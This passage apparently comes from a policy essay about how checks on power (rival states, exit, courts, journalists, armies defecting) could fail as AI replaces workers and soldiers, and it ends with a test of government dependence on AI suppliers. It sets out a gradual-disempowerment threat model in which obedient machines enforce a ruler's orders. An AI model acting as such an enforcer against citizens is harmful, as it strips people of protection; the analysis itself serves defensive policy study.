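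Rival states make it hard for any one ruler to dominate the world. Chinese open-weight models already limit what American companies can charge or withhold. But competition also gives states a reason to automate their armies and industries quickly, which could speed up gradual disempowerment in all of them. If several governments no longer needed their citizens, a balance of power between them would do little to help those citizens.

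Exit means leaving a supplier, a platform or a country. It is already weak in cloud services, where few customers switch. It would disappear if every alternative ran on the same few models, or if every country a person could move to had made the same changes.

These checks could also fail together. Opposition parties, judges and journalists might all rely on the same AI assistants, and a government that no longer needed workers or soldiers could ignore all three more safely. Past dictatorships often ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or another country won a war. If obedient machines replaced soldiers, the army could no longer change sides, and the machines might keep enforcing a ruler's orders after the ruler died.

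Agencies can already test one part of this, their dependence on AI suppliers. If a benefits office can process a week's claims without its AI supplier, the government can still drop that supplier. If it can't, the office can find out which staff, records and software it would need while other suppliers are still available.
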